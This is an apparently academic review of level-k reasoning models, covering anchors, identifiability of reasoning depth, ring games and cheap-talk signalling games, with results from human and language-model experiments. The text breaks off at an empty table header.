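*Out of your mind* (Burchardi and Penczynski, 2014) provides direct evidence about the anchor in people. Subjects played the beauty contest in teams of two. Each member sent the other a suggested number and a message arguing for it. Each then made a final decision, and the computer chose one of the two for the team. The message was a subject's only way to influence the partner, so subjects had an incentive to explain their reasoning. Readers of these messages could often identify the number from which the reasoning began.

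Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with 72 subjects at the University of Virginia.

| | Burchardi and Penczynski | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with an identifiable level-0 belief | 36 | 35 |
| Average belief | 55.28 | 57.57 |
| Standard deviation of beliefs | 12.33 | 21.31 |
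| Beliefs of exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |
| Average number suggested by level-0 subjects | 62.35 | 49.82 |

Burchardi and Penczynski concluded that the beliefs did not differ significantly from 50. Wang and colleagues tested the same data and found an average significantly above 50, as they had in their own data. The difference matters little for a group, since moving the anchor from 50 to 57.57 adds only about a third of a step, but it matters more for individuals. In the newer data, beliefs one standard deviation below and above the average are about 36 and 79. A guess of 33.3 is 0.2 steps from the lower belief and 2.1 steps from the higher one.

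The midpoint may appeal to players because the range has limits. Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) removed those limits in *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games* and found choices closer to equilibrium than in the standard game. They also gave players signals that could help them coordinate, so the missing limits may not explain the whole difference.

The messages also let researchers distinguish what non-strategic players do from what strategic players expect them to do, which the level-k model usually treats as the same. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in the beauty contest, but they did find one in a rearranged 11–20 game, which Goeree, Louis and Zhang introduced in 2018.

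This "Extreme" version arranges the requests in a row of boxes, from 19 at the far left down to 11, with 20 at the far right. A player earns the bonus by picking the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. If level 0 is a request for 20, level 1 is 11, level 2 is 12, and 19 is level 9. Yet most people choose 19 or 20. Of the 31 subjects whom Wang and colleagues classed as level 0, only 39% suggested 20, and another 26% suggested 19. Against players like these, 11 earns only about 18.7 on average, and 19 is the best response. A request for 19 therefore counts as level 1 instead of level 9 if level 0 is based on these subjects' choices.

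This only partly solves the puzzle, because strategic players respond to what they expect level-0 players to do, which may differ from what level-0 players actually do. Of the 21 subjects who stated a belief about level-0 play, 13 expected 20 outright, and the best response to that is still 11. Caution may explain more, since 34 of the 47 subjects who chose 19 or 20 mentioned securing a safe payoff.

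### Does one anchor carry over to other games?

Researchers who can pick a new anchor for each game can make the level-k model fit a wide range of behavior. *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior* (Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden, 2014) tested whether a single anchor would work across games that look the same to someone who isn't thinking strategically. Players saw four or eight labelled boxes with one odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". In one game, both players won by choosing the same box, and in another, by choosing different boxes. In a third, one player hid and the other sought.

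Players who wanted to match chose the odd box 76 to 79% of the time, so under the level-k model the odd box must be the most common level-0 choice. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, so the same should hold in the other games. A level-1 seeker then looks in the odd box, while level-1 hiders and level-1 players trying to mismatch avoid it. Mismatchers choose it again at level 2 and hiders at level 3, and all three roles choose it at level 4. Averaged over the three roles, players should therefore choose the odd box at least a third of the time. Allowing for mistakes lowers this minimum to 31% with four boxes and 28% with eight. Players actually chose it 22% and 16% of the time, respectively.

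To fit these results, level-0 behaviour would have to depend on whether the player is hiding, seeking, matching or mismatching. But a player who responds to such differences is already thinking strategically. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also criticise an earlier level-k model of hide-and-seek by Crawford and Iriberri. The model fitted the data well, but they calculate that plausible versions of it could have fitted 7 of the 18 possible patterns. Crawford (2018) returned to the dispute in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*.

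Wright and Leyton-Brown instead estimate level-0 behaviour from data on how people play. They describe it using general features of the payoffs, such as which action has the best worst-case payoff, so the same description can apply to a new game. This approach would not help with the boxes, which differ only in their labels.

### Which anchor suits a language model?

The human evidence does not show how a language model would choose if it ignored its opponents. Uniform random choice is a doubtful assumption, since each of Teo's models concentrated its beauty-contest answers on one or two numbers. Researchers could ask a model for a number from 0 to 100 without mentioning a game, and use the distribution of its answers as level 0. If the model has a favourite number, such as 33, this baseline would keep researchers from mistaking that preference for a step of reasoning.

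If a model reasons about others, the count should start from the number it expects a naive opponent to choose, which may differ from the numbers it favours itself. Kader and Lee's prompt, for example, describes the opponents as human, so the count there should start from what the model expects a naive person to choose. Researchers could ask the model for that number directly, or adapt Burchardi and Penczynski's method by having the model write a message to persuade a teammate. No published study of reasoning depth in language models seems to have measured this starting point in either way.

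## When does one answer fit several depths?

The level-k model predicts an action for each depth of reasoning. Even if researchers agree on where to start counting, they still have to infer the depth from the action they observe. They can do this only if no two depths lead to the same action, meaning that the map from k to a(k) is one-to-one.

Zhang and Sarkar turn this requirement into a definition. A game is distinguishable within depth K if

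a(k₁) ≠ a(k₂) whenever 0 ≤ k₁ < k₂ ≤ K

In the 11–20 game, K is 9. Requests fall from 20 at level 0 to 11 at level 9, and the best response to 11 is 20, so a level-10 player makes the same request as a level-0 player. Each level's action depends only on the action one level below, so the sequence then repeats every ten levels. A request of 17 therefore fits levels 3, 13, 23 and so on. Level 13 is implausible for a student but harder to rule out for a language model that can write out a long calculation.

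An answer can identify a player's depth of reasoning only if different depths predict different answers. Even then, a player who guesses may happen to pick a number that one of the depths predicts.

### Every finite game runs out of levels

The number of different actions limits how many levels can be told apart in any such game. Suppose the sequence of best responses reaches only n different actions. Levels 0 to n are n + 1 levels, so at least two of them must share an action, and K can be at most n − 1. In a game with only two actions, for example, at least two of the levels 0, 1 and 2 must lead to the same choice.

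The number of levels that can be told apart depends on how many actions the sequence reaches, which can be fewer than the rules allow. The anchor affects this as well as the game. In Zhang and Sarkar's modified 11–20 game, players can request any of 21 amounts from 50 to 70. But the sequence starts at 70 and falls by 2 at each level, so it reaches only the 11 even numbers, and K is 10. If the anchor were 69 and the payoffs stayed the same, the sequence would fall through the odd numbers to 51, jump to 70 and then fall through the even numbers. All 21 requests would then belong to different levels, and a request of 70 would be level 10 instead of level 0.

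The counting argument doesn't apply to the beauty contest if players may use decimals, because 50 × p^k is different for every level k. If the predictions are rounded to whole numbers, however, levels 9, 10 and 11 all give 1, and every level from 12 up gives 0.

### Claims that repeat every two levels

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024) devised a procedure in which a language model predicts its opponent's move before choosing its own, with as many layers of prediction as the researcher wants. In one test, two agents negotiated how to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each agent had its own private values for the items.

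Zhang and Sarkar examine depth in a simplified version with a single round. Each agent claims a bundle of items from a pool q. If the two claims fit within the pool, both agents get what they claimed, and otherwise they get nothing. The best response to an opponent's claim s is to claim everything that is left, q − s. If a level-0 player claims s, a level-1 player claims q − s, and a level-2 player claims q − (q − s), which is s again.

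For example, suppose the pool holds 5 peppers, 4 cherries and 3 strawberries, and the level-0 player claims 3, 2 and 2 of them. The level-1 player claims the remaining 2, 2 and 1. The level-2 player expects that claim and asks for 3, 2 and 2, exactly as the level-0 player did. Every even level makes one claim and every odd level makes the other. If the level-0 player claims exactly half of everything, players at all levels make the same claim. (Odd and even levels can also matter in signalling games.)

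The full negotiation has several rounds of offers, and neither agent knows the other's values, so the proposals may not repeat this neatly. Zhang and colleagues set the depth themselves and scored the negotiations by who won. Their procedure won 59% on average against a range of prompting methods. The repetition doesn't affect that comparison, but it would mislead anyone who tried to infer an agent's depth from its proposals.

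### A contest that the lower number always wins

In a two-player beauty contest, the lower number always wins. The target is two-thirds of the average, which puts it below the midpoint between the two numbers and therefore closer to the lower one. Naming 0 thus wins or ties against any choice. A player can work this out from the rules in one step, without any belief about what the opponent will do.

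Naming 0 is a best response to 50, to 33.3 and to every other number above 0, so it fits every level from 1 upwards. Kader and Lee acknowledge that best responses here are not unique, and list every whole number from 0 to 19 as a best response to 20. Yet they estimate depth using the best guesses 50 × p^k, a formula that does not account for the number of players. Against a single opponent who names 50, the formula gives 33.3, but the number that hits the target is 25.

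Kader and Lee estimate that o1-preview's average number of steps, τ, is 7.09, with a 95% interval from 6.42 to 8.00. This is the highest estimate in their study, well above the model's 4.42 in the standard game with 11 players. They group all players who reason more than four steps into one type that names 0, and a τ of 7.09 puts 84% of players in that group. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how often o1-preview answered 0 or close to 0.

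The prompt may also have helped, because the lower number won in both of its worked examples (10 beat 20, and 20 beat 30). Kader and Lee note that the smaller number always wins, and argue that this makes the two-player game good evidence for their ranking, since deeper reasoning is always an advantage. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored 2.33 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.17, both below their scores in the standard game, and the estimate for human subjects was 0.00. The game is good evidence that o1-preview found the winning answer more reliably than the other models did, but finding that answer does not require seven steps of reasoning, or even two.

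### Levels too close together to tell apart

In the standard beauty contest, each gap between levels is two-thirds of the one before, so an error of the same size is more likely to move a guess into the next level at higher levels. The table shows how often this would happen if players' errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.

| Neighbouring levels | Gap between their guesses | Chance that an error carries a guess past the midpoint |
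|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 16.7 | 0.3% |
| 1 and 2 | 11.1 | 3% |
| 2 and 3 | 7.4 | 11% |
| 3 and 4 | 4.9 | 21% |
| 4 and 5 | 3.3 | 29% |
| 5 and 6 | 2.2 | 36% |

At 50%, a guess would give no information about which of the two levels it came from. Collecting more answers helps only if they all come from the same level, because then the errors average out. If a sample mixes levels 4, 5 and 6, the errors make the answers form a single cluster.

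The guesses for different steps are even closer together in the cognitive hierarchy model. With τ = 1.5, the guesses for steps 3 and 4 are about 1 apart, and the same error would move a guess past their midpoint 43% of the time.

### One guess under two models

A guess can also have different depths under different models of strategic reasoning. A step-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 guesses 26.7, but the level-k formula gives that guess a depth of 1.55.

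Even within the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason to different depths can make the same guess. A player reaches 26.7 in three steps if τ is about 0.85, but in four if τ is about 0.79, because a lower τ makes players expect a larger share of naive opponents, so their guesses fall more slowly with each step. We therefore can't infer both a player's depth of reasoning and the mixture of opponents they expected from a single guess.

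### Choices across many games

One remedy is to have the same player choose in many different games and look for a level that fits all the choices. In 2006, Costa-Gomes and Crawford published an experiment with 16 guessing games designed for this purpose, which Kader and Lee later gave to language models. Each game has two players, and each player aims for their own target, a multiple of the other's guess. The multiples are 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. The players also have different ranges, with lower limits of 100 or 300 and upper limits of 500 or 900. A player whose guess misses the target by a distance d earns

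max(0, 200 − d) + max(0, 100 − d/10)

points. A perfect guess earns 300, and every miss costs something, so each belief about the opponent has only one best response.

In game 5, for example, the first player can guess from 100 to 900 and aims for half the second player's guess. The second player can guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's guess. Level-0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 500 and 300. At level 1, the first player guesses half of 300, or 150. The second player aims for 1.5 times 500, or 750, but can guess no higher than 500, so guesses 500. At level 2, the first player guesses half of that, or 250. The first player's guesses at the first few levels of four of the games are as follows.

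| Level | Game 3 | Game 5 | Game 6 | Game 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| 1 | 600 | 150 | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | 525 | 250 | 175 | 500 |
| 3 | 630 | 112.5 | 100 | 500 |
| 4 | 551.25 | 187.5 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 661.5 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Equilibrium | 750 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

In game 16, all levels above 0 give the same guess, and in game 6, all levels from 3 upwards do. In game 3, by contrast, players reach the equilibrium only at level 11. A player who guesses 551 in game 3 might have matched level 4 by accident, but one who also guesses 188 in game 5, 100 in game 6 and 500 in game 16 has matched it four times.

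The games also help to distinguish the level-k model from the cognitive hierarchy model. In game 5, a level-2 player names 250, while a step-2 player in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5 names 210. But the hierarchy's higher steps are still hard to tell apart, since players at steps 3, 4 and 5 name about 212, 211 and 210.

This method assumes that a player reasons to the same depth in every game. Kader and Lee had each model play all 16 games in one conversation, without telling it any results, and repeated this 100 times. This let them estimate depth separately for each run. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got almost every test question about best responses wrong, were not included. For o1-preview, the average τ was 2.84, far below the 7.09 in the two-player beauty contest.

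### Ring games

Kneeland (2015) used another design, the ring game, in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and one neighbour's, whose payoff depends on the next player's choice, and so on around the ring. One player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. The player one link away only has to assume that this player is rational to predict that action. The player two links away also has to assume that the player in between makes the same assumption.

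The experiment compares two rings that differ only in the payoffs of the player with the best action. The change matters to the other players only if they reason along the links. Someone who thinks one link ahead will respond when sitting next to the altered payoffs, but will make the same choice in both rings when sitting further away. The design assumes that people ignore payoffs too far along the ring for them to reason about. Kneeland argues that this assumption is considerably weaker than those behind other designs.

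Kneeland classed 93% of subjects as rational, and 71% as both rational and believing that others were rational. The shares fell to 44% and 22% at the next two levels of belief about others' beliefs.

These stages are called orders of rationality, and they differ from levels. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2020) explain in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* that a level-k player's beliefs start from an anchor the researcher supplies, while an order of rationality allows any starting beliefs. Ring games therefore avoid the dispute over level 0, but they show only how many layers of belief in other people's rationality a player relies on, not how many steps the player has taken from a particular starting point.

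Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that a game can itself affect, and so invalidate, the order of rationality that researchers infer from it. They propose a new class of games, called e-ring games, to deal with this. Some players may also fit no level at all. In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, players always believe that others reason less far than they do. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, propose a way to detect behaviour that does not fit either model, such as that of a player who thinks the opponent may reason further.

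### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar point out that ring-game studies focus on the depths people reach, about four at most, and state no condition for distinguishing deeper levels. Their Ring 11–20 game combines the ring with the money request game to distinguish those levels. Five players sit in a ring, and each requests a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player earns a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and a bonus of 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-k player believes that both neighbours are at level k − 1.

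Suppose a player expects both neighbours to ask for c. Three requests are worth considering:

- asking for c − 3 pays c − 3 + 10, or c + 7
- asking for c + 7 pays c + 7 + 3, or c + 10, but is possible only if c is 13 or less
- asking for 20 pays 20 without any bonus

If c is 14 or more, the second request is not available and c − 3 pays at least 21, so c − 3 is the best choice. If c is 11, 12 or 13, the second request pays at least 21 and beats both others. Applying these two rules repeatedly from the anchor of 20 gives the whole sequence.

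| Level | Neighbours' expected request | Best response | Payoff | Subtracting 3 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | not allowed |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 | not allowed |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 | not allowed |

The best response to 13 is 20, so level 10 repeats level 0 and K is 9.

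In the last column, subtracting 3 from the previous answer works for three levels and then fails. A player who has noticed the pattern 20, 17, 14, 11 might continue with 8, but 8 earns only 18 against neighbours who ask for 11, less than the 20 that anyone can get for certain. No level matches 8, 5 or 2, so a player who gives one of these answers gets no credit for depth.

Zhang and Sarkar's other three games lack this safeguard. Requests fall by 2 per level in the modified 11–20 game, bids rise by 1 in the all-pay auction, and demands fall by 1 in the Nash demand game. A model that has worked out level 1 can get a deeper answer by multiplying the step. The only exception is level 10 of the Nash demand game. Against a demand of 11, undercutting to 10 earns 80% of 10, or 8, while demanding the remaining 9 earns 9, so the sequence skips from 11 to 9. The best response to 9 is 11, so the answers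 alternate between 11 and 9 from there, as in the item-division game.

In the modified 11–20 game, some best responses are better than a safe 20 only if the player is almost certain of what others will choose. For example, asking for 11 is better only if the chance that the left neighbour asks for 14 is above 90%, so a player with more doubt than that could sensibly ask for 20.

### Following a described opponent

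Zhang and Sarkar removed most of that doubt by describing the opponents in the prompt. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller open models, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct answers ranged from level 1 to level 10. Each model answered every prompt 20 times. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and, in brackets, the percentage that were correct or one level off.

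| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |

The Ring 11–20 results exclude target depth 10, where the correct answer, 20, is also the level-0 answer. Across all conditions of the study, the models answered 20 in 230 of the 320 trials at this depth. Scoring those answers as correct would have credited the models with ten steps of reasoning when they may have done none.

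The ring results are the strongest evidence that the models did more than extend a pattern. Subtracting 3 each time gives the right answer at only three of the nine target depths, or 33%, and all four models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat 33% only narrowly on exact answers, but nearly 98% of its answers were within one level of the target, whereas repeated subtraction would have produced numbers that belong to no level.

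Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped one level short on targets deeper than 4. The best responses in its written calculations were correct, but it calculated too few of them. A model that was always right up to depth 4 and always one level short after that would score 40%, or 44% in Ring 11–20, which is close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's actual scores.

The wording of the prompt also changes at depth 4. For targets 1 to 4, the prompt describes the opponent in ordinary language, for instance as someone who assumes the player is a basic strategist, and the model has to count the levels itself. From target 5 onwards, the prompt gives the opponent's level as a number and states the level-k rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have struggled with the extra depth, or it may have taken the stated number as the level it should play. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of wording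 and depth. Using the numbered format for the shallow opponents as well would help to separate them.

The comparison between models is also weaker because their settings differed. Zhang and Sarkar requested reasoning mode for Qwen and Gemma but left Claude and DeepSeek on their providers' default settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lower scores may therefore partly reflect its settings, although DeepSeek scored well on its provider's defaults.

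High accuracy at following a described recursion doesn't show how many steps a model would take if it had to decide for itself what to expect of an opponent. A model that correctly answers at level 10 against a described level-9 opponent might stop at level 1 or 2 against an opponent it knows nothing about, and might be right to do so. The study doesn't test this with the rules alone, because one condition describes the opponent's level and the other offers the models a record of the opponent's past choices.

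## What can signalling games show about depth?

In a sender–receiver game, the sender sees the state of the world, such as the quality of a product, and sends a message about it to the receiver, who can't see it. The receiver then chooses an action, and both players' payoffs depend on the action and the state. If messages are free and the receiver can't check them, economists call the game cheap talk. It resembles what language models do when they advise people. But depth is harder to measure here than in guessing games in one respect, because players may tell the truth simply because they prefer to, whatever their depth of reasoning.

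### How much a self-interested sender reveals

Crawford and Sobel worked out the standard theory in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) restates it for a simple case and uses that case to test language models. The state ω is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal ω, while the sender wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and their ideal.

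If b is 0, the sender can reveal the state exactly. If b is above 0, exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because a sender facing a receiver who believed every report would gain by adding b. The sender can still give a coarse report, which divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the state. The receiver then chooses the middle of that interval. A sender exactly on the border between two intervals must find both actions equally good, and this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. Since the lengths have to add up to 1, N intervals are possible only if

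2b × N(N − 1) < 1

The limit is 7 intervals for a bias of 0.01, 4 for 0.04, 3 for 0.08 and 2 for 0.12. With a bias of 0.12, the border lies at 0.26 and the receiver's two actions are 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at the border wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the sender can convey no information. For any bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message, so the theory sets only an upper limit on communication.

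### Levels that start from the truth

In most level-k models of cheap talk, level 0 is a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes every message. Researchers number the later steps in two different ways, and the choice changes the depth they report.

In the examples below, a level-k sender best-responds to a level-(k − 1) receiver, and a level-k receiver best-responds to a level-k sender. The level-1 sender therefore exploits a level-0 receiver, which believes its messages. The level-1 receiver anticipates this exploitation, and the level-2 sender anticipates the level-1 receiver's response.

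In the other numbering, players in both roles respond to the level below. A level-1 receiver faces a truthful level-0 sender and believes every message, just as a level-0 receiver does. Level-1 and level-2 senders both face a receiver who believes every message, so they send the same messages. Each further round of reasoning therefore takes two levels.

*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (2022), an experiment with 42 students at Clemson University, uses this second numbering in a cognitive hierarchy model. It estimates an average level of 3.29, which corresponds to about 1.9 rounds of best response for senders and 1.4 for receivers. Both converted figures are much closer than 3.29 to the usual human benchmark of about 1.5.

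### Two states and opposed interests

Suppose the state is either left or right. The receiver wins by choosing the side that matches the state, and the sender wins otherwise.

| Level | Sender | Receiver | Sender under the other numbering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | tells the truth | believes | tells the truth |
| 1 | lies | does the opposite | lies |
| 2 | tells the truth | believes | lies |
| 3 | lies | does the opposite | tells the truth |
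| 4 | tells the truth | believes | tells the truth |
| 5 | lies | does the opposite | lies |

The level-2 sender tells the truth because the level-1 receiver will do the opposite of what the message recommends. A truthful message therefore fits levels 0, 2, 4 and so on, and a lie fits levels 1, 3, 5 and so on. One message shows only whether the level is odd or even. Repeating the game with the same sender adds no information, because a sender at a fixed level does the same thing every time. Under the other numbering, a truthful message fits levels 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8, so it doesn't show whether the level is odd or even.

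Messages carry no information in equilibrium, but they also carry none if senders lie at random half the time. If half the messages in a group are lies, the group may be in equilibrium, mixing odd and even levels of reasoning, or guessing.

### Five states and a sender who exaggerates

A longer scale reduces this ambiguity because senders can exaggerate by different amounts. Let the state be a whole number from 1 to 5. The receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action one higher. A level-1 sender adds one to the truth. A level-1 receiver subtracts one, so a level-2 sender adds two, and so on until the scale ends.

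To work out every case, suppose the receiver chooses the average of the states a message could have come from, and treats a message that no sender should send as coming from state 1. Suppose also that a sender who is indifferent between two messages picks the higher one. The messages are then as follows.

| Level of sender | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
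| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 and above | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In state 1, the message identifies senders at levels 0, 1 and 2, but senders at level 3 and above all send 4. A level-3 receiver who reads 5 knows only that the state is between 2 and 5, and chooses 3.5. A level-4 sender in state 1 wants an action of 2. Sending 4 leads to an action of 1, and sending 5 leads to 3.5. Because 1 is closer to 2, this sender stays with 4, as do all deeper senders. Their messages also form an equilibrium, in which the receiver learns only whether the state is 1.

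Fewer levels can be told apart in higher states. In state 3, senders at level 2 and above all send the same message. In state 4, this starts at level 1, and in state 5 every sender says 5. A researcher who drew mostly high states would therefore learn very little about depth. A stronger conflict of interest also makes more levels indistinguishable. If the sender wants an action two above the state, a level-2 sender already says 5 in every state.

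A receiver's choice can reveal as much about depth as a message sent in state 1. A receiver who reads the message 4 chooses 4 at level 0, 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2, and 1 at level 3 and above.

### Flipping the incentives

If both players want the same action, the sender has reason to tell the truth to a receiver who will believe it, and the receiver has reason to believe a truthful sender. Players at every level in both roles then behave like level 0, so researchers cannot infer depth from a truthful message. They can still use this condition as a comparison by having the same sender play under aligned and then opposed interests.

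| Aligned interests | Opposed interests | Levels that fit in the two-state game |
|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | 0, 2, 4 and so on |
| truth | lie | 1, 3, 5 and so on |
| lie | truth or lie | none |

A sender who switches from truth to lies when the incentives change has responded to them. The switch also makes it unlikely that the sender misread the labels or sends false messages regardless of the game, but it doesn't show whether the sender is at level 1 or level 3. Telling the truth under both sets of incentives doesn't settle the sender's level either.

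### Honest or shallow?

A sender who tells the truth under opposed interests may not have thought about the receiver, which is level 0. The sender may instead have expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message suggests, which makes the truth a best response at level 2 or 4. Or the sender may have seen that a lie would bring a higher payoff but preferred not to tell one. The last possibility matters especially for language models, because developers train them to be honest.

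The sender's belief about the receiver helps separate these cases. If the sender expects the receiver to believe the message, telling the truth gives up money, which suggests honesty or inattention. If the sender expects distrust, telling the truth serves the sender's own interest. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, cite a 2009 experiment by Sutter in which many senders deceived by telling the truth, expecting the receiver not to trust it.

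Receiver choices help because a receiver sends no message and so cannot lie. Someone who always tells the truth as a sender but discounts other people's messages as a receiver shows that they can anticipate exaggeration, so their truthfulness is unlikely to come from failing to see that lying could benefit them. This comparison assumes that people reason to a similar depth in both roles, which may be wrong because interpreting a message can be harder than choosing one.

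### What people reveal

People usually communicate more than equilibrium predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports a laboratory test of Crawford and Sobel's theory. Senders' messages were more informative than in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. But average payoffs were very close to the equilibrium prediction, so payoffs alone would not have revealed the difference.

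The level-k model offers an explanation. Each round of best response removes only part of the influence of the truthful starting point, so the messages of players who stop early still carry information. According to Lafky and colleagues, Crawford first applied the model to communication in 2003, in a game where players send messages about what they intend to do, and Cai and Wang were the first to use it to explain laboratory data. Kawagoe and Takizawa also considered it as an explanation in 2009, for games in which the sender has private information.

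In 2010, Wang, Spezio and Camerer used a five-state game in which senders had an incentive to exaggerate. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated it with Taiwanese subjects, who also played a simplified version with three states. Hsieh and Wang again found overcommunication and sorted the subjects into levels. The three-state version is easier to understand but distinguishes fewer levels, because when the sender wants an action one above the state, every sender from level 2 up says 3.

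The level-k models in Cai and Wang and in Wang, Spezio and Camerer did not allow for a preference for telling the truth, so a subject who disliked lying could have counted as a shallow reasoner. Two later experiments tried to separate dislike of lying from shallow reasoning.

Lafky and colleagues had senders observe a colour, blue or green, and say "blue", "green" or "either blue or green". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The table shows the two players' payoffs for each choice.

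| Receiver's choice | Sender's payoff if blue | Sender's payoff if green | Receiver's payoff if blue | Receiver's payoff if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z. But a sender might expect the receiver to believe every message. When the colour is blue, this sender does best by saying "blue", which leads to X and a payoff of 80. When it is green, the sender does best by saying "either", which leads to Z and a payoff of 50. Saying "blue" would lead to X and a payoff of 30, and saying "green" would lead to Y and a payoff of 10. A purely selfish sender with this belief would therefore never say anything false.

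Lafky and colleagues used the team method of Burchardi and Penczynski, in which partners send each other a suggestion with their reasons, to find out what senders believed. Most truthful messages were best responses to the sender's stated beliefs. The same subjects also reported private information to the experimenter in a task with no other player, and their truthfulness there was a poor predictor of their truthfulness in the game. The experimenters also told subjects whether the current round would count towards the opponent's pay. They found no evidence that this changed subjects' behaviour, as it should have if concern for the opponent made people honest. They conclude that strategic thinking explains overcommunication better than a preference for truth does.

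The Clemson experiment separated honesty from depth by changing the available messages. The state ran from 1 to 5, and the sender wanted an action two above it. In some rounds senders could name only a single number, and in others they could also name a range of three numbers. In the single-number rounds, 51% of messages were 5, and the average state when senders chose that message was 3.28. When the state was below 5, senders told the truth only 15% of the time.

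When the state is 1, the sender wants an action of 3 and can get it by saying "3" if the receiver believes the message. Saying "1" instead costs the sender about 57 cents, while saying "1, 2 or 3" leads the receiver to choose 2 and costs only 25 cents. A sender who would give up up to 42 cents to avoid a false statement therefore lies when only exact numbers are allowed, but uses the range when it is allowed too. A sender with no preference for truth has no reason to use the range here.

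In *Communication-Enhancing Vagueness*, senders used ranges for 45% of their messages, and 57% of those ranges contained the true state. Most versions of the level-k model without honesty predict that at most 20% of messages would be ranges. In the best-fitting model, about 27% of subjects would give up 42 cents rather than state something false, though the 42-cent figure is uncertain because nearby values fit almost as well. The estimated share of honest subjects had a wide margin of error when it was based on the rounds with only exact numbers, which suggests that an ordinary cheap-talk game can show little about honesty.

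An estimated 32% of senders also used one round of best response, and 40% used two. Among receivers, an estimated 16% believed what they read, 42% reasoned for one round and the remaining 42% for two or more. The model fitted much of the behaviour, but receivers trusted low messages more than it predicted. Both experiments suggest that limited reasoning explains more of people's overcommunication than honesty does. That finding may not apply to language models, whose honesty depends partly on training.

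### A signalling game that needs no second step

Jia and colleagues included a signalling game among the 13 games they used to estimate τ for language models. Estimates for this game range from 0.339 for InternLM V2 to 3.980 for o1. GPT-4o's estimate is 3.590, higher than the 3.079 for both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models. In the other games, GPT-4o's estimates never exceed 2.

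These estimates come from choices in payoff tables rather than from the content of messages. The sender sees a real and a fake table, and the receiver has to infer which one applies. But in the two example tables that Jia and colleagues print, each player has one action that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and that action is the same in both tables. A player can therefore choose it without predicting the opponent or knowing which table is real. As in their prisoner's dilemma, a high τ can come from consistently choosing the better action, so the high scores don't show three or four rounds of reasoning about messages.

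### Language models as biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues analysed messages but did not fit levels to them. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B the role of sender in the game with states from 0 to 1. The prompt stated the exact state, the bias and the payoff rule. With five biases, three wordings of the prompt and 200 states for each combination, the four models produced 12,000 messages, of which 98.4% contained a number.

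The researchers fitted a straight line relating the number in the message to the true state. They also measured how much a receiver could learn from the messages, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which twentieth of the range contains the state).

| Bias b | Fitted report | Information in the messages | Information in the most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
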